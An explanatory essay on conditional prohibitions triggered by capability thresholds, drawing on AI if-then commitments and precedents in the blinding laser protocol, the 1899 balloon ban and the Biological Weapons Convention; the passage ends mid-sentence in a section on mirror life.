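# Conditional Prohibitions Triggered by Future Capability Thresholds

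## What is a conditional prohibition?

A conditional prohibition is a restriction that parties agree on in advance but that takes effect only if a stated event occurs. Arms-control treaties and domestic laws contain versions of it, and several AI companies have included it in their own policies since late 2023. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through the example of an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and only a few of those would want to. A model that could coach anyone through the work would remove the protection that this lack of knowledge provides.

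Karnofsky's rule does not restrict models that lack this ability. If a model acquires it, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions must hold the model back until it can. Karnofsky calls this kind of promise an if-then commitment: if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with delay if they are not. Karnofsky was an interested party who had helped develop the approach in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and who disclosed being married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies using it.

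Conditional prohibitions respond to the prematurity objection, that governments should not ban a technology before they know its dangers, its benefits and the form it will take. An early ban may outlaw the wrong thing or prevent benefits that nobody has yet seen. This objection has been raised in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that it makes little sense to base a ban on the current state of the technology, since the technology may improve. Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023) reported that US officials thought a ban premature and too narrow after 33 nations had called for a treaty.

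*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Under a conditional prohibition, the parties agree on a rule while the evidence is still uncertain, but they don't restrict the technology until the evidence shows that it has reached the threshold. Karnofsky thought that people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive could accept the same text, because those who expect it soon would get safeguards soon, and those who think it will never arrive would pay for little more than testing.

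### The parts of the rule

Every conditional prohibition needs a trigger, a restricted act, evidence, a decider and a release condition, and most also have an escape clause.

The trigger is the event or finding that brings the restriction into force. Here it is a capability threshold, a trigger defined by what a technology can do. The threshold is met when the model can advise a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky's notes describe the actor as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and they put a substantial chance at roughly more than 10 percent. Karnofsky did not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, which is a large gap because the rule's benefits and drawbacks depend on which weapons it covers. A follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential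 Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), partly fills this gap by focusing on threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. Its six candidate triggers include an AI R&D threshold, the point at which AI automates or greatly speeds up AI research itself.

The restricted act is what people may no longer do once the trigger is met. Karnofsky proposes restricting deployment and storage, and ties each to its own safeguard. A developer that may not store a model should not finish training it, so Karnofsky expected the storage limit to mean a pause in development once warning signs appeared.

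In practice, such rules apply mainly to developers of frontier models, the models at or near the most capable level yet built. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Both definitions are relative, so a model can fall behind the frontier without losing any of its abilities. The label can therefore be used to decide who must run tests, but not as a capability threshold. It can also miss a specialised system that is dangerous in one field but mediocre in general.

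Someone then has to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. The usual instrument is a capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do a specified dangerous or important task. The ideal experiment for Karnofsky's trigger would give novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group working without the model. Nobody can run it, for obvious reasons. Karnofsky described a series of substitutes:

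- laboratory work on harmless stand-ins that pose similar difficulties;
- trials in which a human expert, reached over a chat channel, plays the part of the future model, to learn where novices most need help;
- questions about chemistry and biology, the cheapest option and the kind of simple test that most developers were running in 2024.

Simple question-and-answer tests are informative mainly when a model fails them. A model that cannot answer the questions probably cannot coach a novice, but one that answers them well may not be able to either. For models that pass, Karnofsky's follow-up proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model did well even on these, the developer would have no practical way left to show that it was harmless,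 and should arguably act as though the trigger had been met. A developer can also leave a safety margin by acting when tests suggest that the threshold is near.

A rule has to specify in advance what happens if tests establish neither safety nor danger. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 multiple companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025 for a similar reason. More than nine months later, Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, and that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line".

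Who decides whether a prohibition applies is a separate question from what the tests show. In 2024 the developer decided, with some provision for informing the board and for outside audits, though Karnofsky hoped that regulators would take over. The weakness of this arrangement is that the developer can also change the rule. Anthropic's original policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic objected that nobody has committed to pausing under a condition if they can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that the policy had always been open to revision. Both points can be true, so any account of who decides should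 cover who can amend the rule as well as who applies it.

A release condition states what must be true before the restriction lifts. In Karnofsky's example, the model may be released once the safeguards work. Treaties are usually vaguer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They mostly regulate how a single state may leave. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), known as New START, limited strategic nuclear arms for ten years, extendable by at most five. It expired on 5 February 2026, according to the reference entry *New START*, and its expiry did not depend on any finding that the danger had passed. Finke gives one reason why better conditions are hard to write. A good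 condition should track the real level of risk, and everyone should be able to tell when the parties have met it, but progress in safety research or in society's resilience is hard to measure unambiguously.

Finally, an escape clause lets a party loosen its own restriction, usually because others have not accepted it. Karnofsky's sample wording would free a developer if a rival outside the rule came close to building a more capable model. METR's suggested version is stricter. The developer must first exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, and must then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its work is no longer safe. New START's withdrawal article similarly let a state leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, provided that it named the events. In each case the party that wants to leave decides whether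 it may, which makes the agreement easier to sign but harder for others to rely on.

### The logical form

Without its details the rule is short. Let C stand for what a model can do, T for the threshold, and S for the statement that the required safeguards are in place. Karnofsky's rule, applied to a restricted act such as deployment, is then:

*The act is forbidden if C ≥ T and not S.*

An outright ban at the threshold drops the second condition:

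*The act is forbidden if C ≥ T.*

Both rules permit the act for a model below the threshold and forbid it for a model above the threshold that lacks safeguards. If a model above the threshold has safeguards in place, only Karnofsky's rule permits the act, which gives the developer a reason to build the safeguards early. But his rule also requires a second judgement, whether the safeguards are good enough, and this may be as hard as judging the capability. Karnofsky suggests checking the safeguards by red teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to draw the dangerous behaviour out of the model and certifies the protections only if it cannot.

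Sometimes the two rules coincide. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its training to refuse dangerous requests, so S is not achievable with current methods. Karnofsky therefore stated the possible rule for open models as a plain ban, under which a model with the capability "cannot be released as an open model". He also warned that open models have large benefits, and that a risk serious enough to justify guarding a private model may not justify giving up those benefits.

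Proposals to limit training compute contain both kinds of rule. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It is easier to count than capability but only loosely tied to it, because, as Finke points out, better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a fixed cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical thresholds. A "strict" threshold prohibits the activity above it, while a "regulated" one requires a licence or monitoring, so official permission roughly takes the place of S. The strict limits on total training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the regulated ones from 10^22 to 10^25.

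Whether a compute limit is a conditional prohibition depends as much on its size as on its wording. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A strict limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP therefore bans something companies already do. A limit of 10^27 FLOP was still above the largest runs in 2025, and only a limit that companies have not yet reached is conditional in the sense used here.

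### Four related forms

Several kinds of rule restrict technology that is not yet fully developed. They differ in when the restriction begins and what, if anything, ends it.

- A pre-emptive ban is already in force, on something that does not yet exist or is not yet in use. Example: the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons.
- A ban that starts at a trigger lies dormant until the stated event. Example: if a model can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer may not publish the weights.
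- A ban that lasts until a release condition is met begins at once and has a stated end. Example: the 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental work, until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public buy-in.
- A consultation clause obliges the parties to talk about a future development, but not to stop it. Example: under New START, a party that believed a new kind of strategic offensive arm was emerging could raise the matter in a joint commission.

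These forms can be combined. Karnofsky's rule starts at a trigger and ends, for any given model, when the safeguards are ready. But the choice between a trigger and a release condition determines who bears the burden of proof, because while the evidence is inconclusive, the technology remains allowed under the first and banned under the second. Release conditions can be very demanding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that the conditions for lifting its restrictions might include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Anyone who thinks it is too early to ban superintelligence will object to that rule as soon as it takes effect, but could sign a rule with a distant trigger because it would not restrict anything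 yet.

Many of the precedents that advocates cite are pre-emptive bans, and the best known is the protocol on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented it to diplomats in 2015 as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. The protocol is only a partial precedent for a conditional prohibition, because states made a single decision about a weapon then close to production and left no later threshold to detect. No government had to stop a programme because a dormant rule had taken effect. The laser ban therefore provides evidence about whether states will bind themselves early, but not about triggers.

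## What does the ban on blinding lasers show about banning a weapon early?

### Two earlier attempts

Governments had tried at least twice before 1995 to restrict a weapon early, and both times they had to decide how to handle future inventions. In the first case, according to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, an entry in a Swedish legal database, Russian military authorities invented a bullet in 1863 that exploded on contact with something hard, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. A version from 1867 exploded on contact with soft substances, which would include a human body. In 1868, governments agreed in the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* not to use explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes in wars among themselves. The agreement lapsed automatically if a state outside it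 joined the war.

In the declaration's final clause, the parties reserved the right to reach a further understanding "whenever a precise proposition shall be drawn up in view of future improvements" in weapons. This resembles a consultation clause but is weaker, because it does not oblige anyone to talk. No matter how dangerous a new weapon might be, nothing happens until a government drafts a proposal, and the others may reject it.

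At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates agreed to ban bombing from the air, which hardly anyone had managed to do. When Austrian forces tried to bomb Venice with small balloons in 1849, the wind carried them back over the Austrian lines. A sub-committee first voted for a permanent ban, but Captain Crozier, an American delegate, persuaded the full committee to limit it to five years. The argument for the limit was that the balloons of the day were too inaccurate to be worth using and might hit people with no part in the war. Inventors might solve this problem, the argument continued, and governments should then be free to reconsider. The final text, *Declaration (IV,1)* of 29 July 1899, also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", so a state could not avoid the ban by building a different kind of flying machine.

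A capability threshold starts a restriction when a technology becomes powerful, whereas the Hague time limit ended one at about the time the technology might become useful. The same conference rejected limits on gunpowder, high explosives and field guns, all of which armies relied on. Crozier told the delegates that whenever they had declined to restrict a weapon, it was to protect its "efficacy".

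The balloon ban was in force from September 1900 to September 1905, according to the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. By the time Belgium proposed renewing it in 1907, aircraft had improved. *The Peace Convention*, a Press Association cable sent that August, reported thirty powers in favour, five against, including France and Russia, and nine abstentions. Germany's support depended on everyone else agreeing. The renewed ban was to last until the close of a third peace conference, according to the text reproduced by the Human Rights Library. That conference never met, so the ban is formally still in force, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. But Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it, and France, Germany,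 Italy, Japan and Russia neither signed nor ratified it. Since it applied only to wars between its parties, it placed no legal limit on the air raids of the First World War.

### How the laser ban came about

Sweden had raised the danger of blinding lasers at expert conferences in the 1970s, with little effect. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal, arguing that it would cause unnecessary suffering, which the laws of war had long prohibited. A few states with an interest in such weapons objected. Most other states thought the weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), an account by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the later negotiations. The conference only appealed to governments to take care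 when developing new weapons.

The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. At the first, specialists in lasers, eye medicine, psychology and law considered whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons and whether they would cause blindness. The second examined the technical and medical effects in detail. The third compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill one. The last brought together 37 officials from 22 countries, who attended in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding, but the great majority wanted a specific rule.

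Armies may lawfully shoot enemy soldiers, so the argument that blinding them is better than killing them is hard to dismiss. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, replied that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of those they hit. About half of the wounded return to duty within fifty days, whereas nobody can restore a retina that a laser has destroyed. The alternative to being blinded was therefore often a wound that would heal rather than death. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) also argued that an army might blind soldiers to make them easier to shoot, in which case the laser would save no lives.

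Concern about landmines led France in 1993 to ask for a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states can attach protocols on particular weapons. The review created an opportunity to negotiate on blinding lasers. Most governments wanted to discuss only mines, but Sweden pressed until the mandate left room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on the lasers. The United States was the only delegation to oppose any protocol on the subject. Its opposition mattered because the conference seemed likely to require consensus, which would let one state block the text.

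That spring two portable weapons came close to the market. Norinco, a Chinese state company, advertised its ZM-87 as able "to injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and claimed it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres. The US Army said the American Laser Countermeasure System, mounted on an M16 rifle, could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck thought these products helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer regard such weapons as a distant problem.

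American policy then changed within weeks. Human Rights Watch had published details of ten US laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, in July. On 31 August the army signed a $16.8 million contract for fifty of the rifle-mounted systems, the first step in a plan to buy about 2,500. The next day Perry prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to blind permanently and announced that the United States would support an international ban. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted system on 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were settling the wording of Protocol IV, which they adopted on 13 October 1995. The ban was early in that no army had deployed these weapons widely, but the United States had been developing them for about twenty years, at a cost of more than $400 million by some estimates.

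### What the text prohibits

Article 1 of the CCW Review Conference's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. The American delegation took "specifically" to include weapons with blinding as one of several functions, while the French delegation took it to mean weapons with no other function. At the ICRC's urging, the delegates wrote the American reading into the text, so a state cannot avoid the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second use.

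The ban's test depends on a weapon's purpose. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and Human Rights Watch conceded that some of these differ little technically from laser weapons. A threshold based only on capability, such as enough power to destroy a retina at one kilometre, would probably have banned some of this equipment too. Defining the weapon by its purpose spared useful lasers but made the rule harder to check, because an inspector can measure a beam more easily than establish what its designer intended.

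"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The American delegation wanted the phrase so that the ban would not cover lasers aimed at optical equipment. Binoculars concentrate a laser beam onto the eye, and a weapon designed to blind only people looking through binoculars or gunsights arguably falls outside the definition.

Article 1 also forbids states to transfer the banned weapons to anyone. Austria had argued that a party could otherwise hand them to a state outside the protocol, which would be free to use them. According to Peters, this was the first time states had outlawed both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon.

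Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid permanently blinding people with any other military laser. An earlier draft would have prohibited anyone from using a laser to blind as a method of warfare, whatever the laser was designed for. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges, and the final version places the duty on the state. Germany's delegation objected that the people who might be blinded deserved more concern than the soldiers who might be charged.

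Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. Negotiators added the words on optical equipment in late informal talks, apparently to win over delegations that were unhappy with Article 2. Doswald-Beck and Peters both argue that the exemption cannot excuse firing at a soldier who is looking through binoculars. The beam blinds the soldier directly and does not damage the binoculars, so the injury is hardly incidental. Their reading is sensible, but the wording leaves room to dispute it.

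Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to visual acuity below 20/200. Someone below this level cannot see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight sees at 200. A leading specialist on laser injuries told delegates that acuity was the wrong measure because it tracks how blurred a person's vision is, as with cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. Several delegations nevertheless insisted on a figure so that they could tell whether someone had broken the rule, and acuity was the only internationally recognised scale. The delegates adopted the threshold but kept the verbal description, which fitted the injury better, alongside it.

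The protocol has large omissions. It still allows states to develop, produce and stockpile blinding lasers, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention forbids all three activities for biological weapons. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. The protocol does not provide for inspections. Austria proposed a modest article requiring the parties to consult each other about problems of interpretation, but the conference dropped it, mainly for lack of time.

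Lasers that only dazzle are also outside the ban, because their effect is temporary. But some of the experts cited by Human Rights Watch doubted that anyone could build such a laser, since a beam that dazzles at long range may blind at short range. To dazzle without blinding, a soldier would have to judge the distance correctly and allow for smoke and dust.

### Why states agreed

Campaigners usually credit the ban to early action. Armies had not yet built their tactics around the weapon, and few companies or officers stood to lose much from a ban. But the proposal failed in 1986, when the weapons seemed remote, and succeeded only in 1995, when two of them were about to go on sale, so being early was not enough on its own. Governments seem to have needed the threat to be near enough to take seriously while the weapons were still easy to give up, and for lasers the period when both were true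 was short.

Low military value also made the decision easier. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that "there were no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding lasers. The lasers need a clear line of sight, and the operator often cannot tell whether the beam has hit. By the 1990s, guided weapons could do much of the same job from farther away. Human Rights Watch and Peters, who worked for it as a consultant, were campaigning for a ban, so their low opinion of the weapon deserves somewhat less weight. The army did plan to buy 2,500 of the lasers, but its officials admitted in July 1995 that they had not yet worked out specific tactics for using them.

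It is harder to tell how much public revulsion contributed to the laser ban. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and medical and veterans' associations joined the campaign. Lodal also mentioned that many people were uncomfortable with the weapon. Landmines provoked far more public anger than lasers did, yet the talks on them at the same conference broke down in Vienna, and governments needed further sessions in 1996 to amend the rules. Armies already owned and used mines. Revulsion therefore cannot explain the difference between the two results, though it may have been necessary for the laser ban.

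The narrow definition may explain why the holdouts could sign, but it doesn't explain why the United States gave up its rifle-mounted laser. Article 1 closely follows the policy that Perry had announced three weeks before the conference, and Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had drafted this policy to protect all of its existing programmes. If so, the Pentagon soon changed its plan. It cancelled the laser even though it had described it as a weapon against optical equipment, which the protocol arguably allows.

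Self-interest was probably part of the reason for that decision. The US Marine Corps had warned that its own troops risked permanent blindness when they used binoculars and laser rangefinders, and American forces relied heavily on such equipment. When the Pentagon announced the cancellation, it spoke of a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. An army that expects to be a main target of a weapon has a reason to support a ban even if the weapon works.

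The history of the balloon ban shows how much low military value matters to an early ban. Bombing balloons and blinding lasers were both easy to give up because armies expected little from them. Most of the great powers declined to renew the balloon ban once aircraft had improved. Blinding lasers have not become comparably more valuable, so Protocol IV has not been tested in the same way.

### Compliance since 1995

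Protocol IV entered into force on 30 July 1998, after twenty states had ratified it. The early signs were good, including the American cancellation and indications, reported by Doswald-Beck, that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from the market. Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), a campaign memo to CCW delegates, stated that nobody had used blinding laser weapons in any conflict, but gave no evidence. Without inspections, outsiders cannot easily tell whether states have kept such weapons in storage.

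In November 1995, a US Army legal memo argued that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier, which implied that the ban covered only mass blinding. Two members of Congress protested that this would make the protocol meaningless. Defence Secretary Perry sided with them in May 1996 and added that the Pentagon did not intend to spend money developing weapons it could not use. The protocol has no body that could have settled the question, so the correction depended on a defence secretary who supported the ban.

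### A precedent for autonomous weapons?

Mines Action Canada argues that the protocol should encourage governments to ban autonomous weapons in the same way. The protocol shows that CCW members can prohibit a weapon before armies deploy it, and that such a ban need not hold back the underlying technology, since armies and civilians still use lasers for many other purposes. This is a good answer to the prematurity objection's concern about lost benefits. Supporters can also point out that the blinding laser's low value was not obvious beforehand, since the US Army had spent two decades on the weapon and had just ordered more.

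The memo claims, less convincingly, that negotiators put military considerations aside because the humanitarian ones were overwhelming. Britain and the United States spent much of the conference trying to keep rangefinders, targeting lasers and weapons against optics out of the ban, and they got most of what they wanted in the text.

The best argument against the precedent starts from those concessions. Armies could give up the single effect of blinding and keep almost everything else lasers do for them. Autonomy is a way of controlling many kinds of weapon, and it may let them react faster or keep working when an enemy jams their radio links. A state that gives it up could be at a serious disadvantage against one that does not, whereas a soldier without a blinding laser still has a rifle. Autonomy is also harder to see from outside, because the same drone might wait for a person's approval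 or attack without it, depending on its software.

This argument is strongest against a ban on all autonomous weapons. A closer parallel to Protocol IV would ban only one use that armies value little and many people find repugnant. It might ban machines that hunt individual people, for example, and exempt defences against incoming missiles. It is uncertain whether armies would value such machines as little as they valued blinding lasers, and the longer governments wait to find out, the more some of them may have to give up.

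## How do the rules on biological weapons cover science that does not exist yet?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. It entered into force on 26 March 1975, and almost every state is now a member, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Governments settled the text in 1971, about two years before scientists first spliced foreign genes into a living bacterium. In a UN legal note from January 2021, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, the legal scholar Tuzmukhamedov reported that no state had yet proposed an amendment.

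### A ban based on purpose

Article I obliges states "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose, such as protection against disease, can justify. The rule applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" and contains no list of germs. Specialists call this test a general purpose criterion because the same microbe may be lawful or unlawful depending on what it is for. Article I also bans equipment designed to deliver agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

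The phrase "never in any circumstances" in the Biological Weapons Convention also means that a member may not make biological weapons even if its enemy does. The 1868 declaration on explosive bullets, by contrast, stopped applying if a country that had not joined it entered the war.

In August 2026 Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who was chairing talks on the convention, mentioned reports that people had used AI to design viruses never seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). If a laboratory makes such a virus, the convention applies without amendment, because the virus is a biological agent however it was designed. Whether it is lawful depends on why the laboratory made it and how much it holds. If the virus infects only bacteria, and doctors want to try it against infections that resist antibiotics, a few vials are lawful. If the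 laboratory chose the virus because it spreads easily between people, and is growing hundreds of litres that no vaccine project needs, the state responsible is in breach.

A list drawn up in 1972 would have included anthrax and plague but not this virus, and states would have had to agree to add it. A numerical threshold, such as a minimum death rate among infected people, would have let a weapons designer stay just below the limit. A threshold based on human deaths would also have missed agents that attack crops.

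In 1948, a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb. This wording also covers unknown inventions, but applying it requires an estimate of how destructive a weapon is. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies as soon as a state starts developing an agent for a hostile purpose, regardless of how well the agent works.

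The BWC is therefore a pre-emptive ban, with no trigger for anyone to detect. It also largely avoids the objection that such a ban is premature, because it automatically allows any peaceful use that scientists discover later, so governments did not need to predict the benefits of future biology.

The drawback is that purposes are harder to establish than quantities or death rates. Tuzmukhamedov notes that the convention does not define "peaceful purposes" or ban research on defences against biological weapons. A defence laboratory may have to make an engineered virus to test a vaccine against it, and for some time this work may look the same as the early stages of a weapons programme. Article I does not mention research, so states can also disagree about when research becomes development. PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents*, an entry in a reference guide to hazards, describes grey areas around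 formulations and applications that differ from historical ones. With a numerical limit, honest scientists would at least know whether they were complying.

### How the treaty keeps up with science

Article XII provides for conferences to review how the convention is working. The conferences must take into account "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention", according to UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*. States have held them roughly every five years since 1980.

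The conferences have mainly confirmed that the ban covers new fields. In 1986 the second conference declared that Article I applied to developments in microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology (University of Bradford, *Lecture No 8*, 2024). In 2006 the sixth affirmed that the convention covers all agents "naturally or artificially created or altered" (United Nations, 2011). These declarations do not extend the ban, but they make it harder for a government to claim that its new technique falls outside it.

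They are much less useful for deciding whether a particular project is lawful. The conferences work by consensus, so a state under suspicion can block a finding against itself, and biology can change a great deal in the five years between them. The conferences can also weaken the review process. In 2016 the eighth conference ended the summer meetings at which experts discussed new science, according to The Trench's *BTWC 8th RevCon Final Document*. States later revived the meetings.

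### Why nobody checks

Other arms-control treaties of the period had some means of checking compliance. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles by satellite. The BWC only obliges its members to consult one another about problems and lets them complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate unless a permanent member vetoes it.

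The Soviet Union was a permanent member of the UN Security Council and one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositary governments. After ratifying the treaty, it secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation supposedly making civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but the encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes a judgement that Russia never accounted for the programme or for the activities Russia inherited and continued.

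Better drafting would not have prevented the Soviet violation, because anthrax was a familiar agent and the purpose was plainly hostile. A treaty that covers every future invention can still fail to restrain a government that expects to keep its work secret. When Soviet delegates joined the 1986 declaration that Article I covered genetic engineering, Soviet scientists were using it to improve their weapons.

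States tried to fix this weakness in the 1990s. The third review conference asked experts to identify possible ways to verify compliance, and their work led to negotiations on a binding protocol. The draft would have set up an international organisation whose inspectors would visit declared biological sites regularly and investigate suspicious ones. Governments could not agree on export controls or on how intrusive the visits should be. The negotiations stopped after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence work and commercial secrets at risk.

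A purpose-based ban may avoid technical thresholds only until someone tries to enforce it. Article I can do without lists and numbers because it concerns purpose, but an inspectorate needs them to decide which laboratories must declare themselves. The contents page of one version of the draft, in the United Nations document archive, includes sections on lists of agents, equipment and thresholds, all in the square brackets that diplomats put around text they have not agreed.

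### The talks in 2026

The ninth review conference, in 2022, put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) reported that the group failed to adopt its final report in December 2025 and scheduled an extra session for February 2026. Most delegations broadly supported the draft, but Iran and Russia raised objections, and the group works by consensus.

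Delegates made real progress on scientific review in August 2026. Under their draft, a review group would report to member states every year and give each review conference a compilation covering the previous five years. States could also set up temporary groups on particular topics. This would be much faster than the present system, but the reports would not restrict anything by themselves, so the mechanism resembles a consultation clause more than a trigger.

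The plans for verification are more modest. Twenty-five years after the protocol failed, governments are still negotiating the creation of another working group, which would discuss possible measures. The United States has questioned whether the text should refer to "legally-binding" measures. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on almost all the topics the new group might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

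Delegates had by then accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft report, at least informally, but every passage is provisional until states accept the whole. In December 2001 a review conference adjourned for a year even though its president considered the final declaration 95 per cent ready. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, identified controls on transfers as especially contentious. Some states want easier access to materials and technology for peaceful work, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme.

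The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week so that the 2027 review conference could act on it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process might collapse without an agreement. Even if delegates agree on the report, it may take effect slowly. Meyer wanted the 2027 conference to put its decisions into practice at once, because the next one is not due until 2032.

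### Mirror life

A ban on hostile purposes does not stop well-meaning scientists from making something catastrophic. This gap is central to the debate about mirror life, organisms built entirely from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins, and a mirror organism would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to in ten to 30 years.

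In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that the immune system displays to its own cells, and do not reliably provoke antibodies. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Mirror bacteria would struggle to eat some ordinary food, but many common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and their mirror versions could too.

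The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would invade many ecosystems and cause widespread lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They acknowledged that their analysis was uncertain, and most of them had begun as sceptics. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, some of them had received a $3 million grant in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. The warning is more credible because these researchers were arguing against their own project. But they also thought that mirror bacteria had little practical value, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. Supporters of the ban were therefore asking people to give up little, as with blinding lasers.

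The BWC would already forbid a state to make mirror bacteria as a weapon. It would not forbid a university to make them out of curiosity or a company to make them for producing drugs. Adamala and colleagues feared accidents as well as attacks, so they proposed rules that would apply whatever the purpose. Their recommendations become stricter as work gets closer to a living organism:

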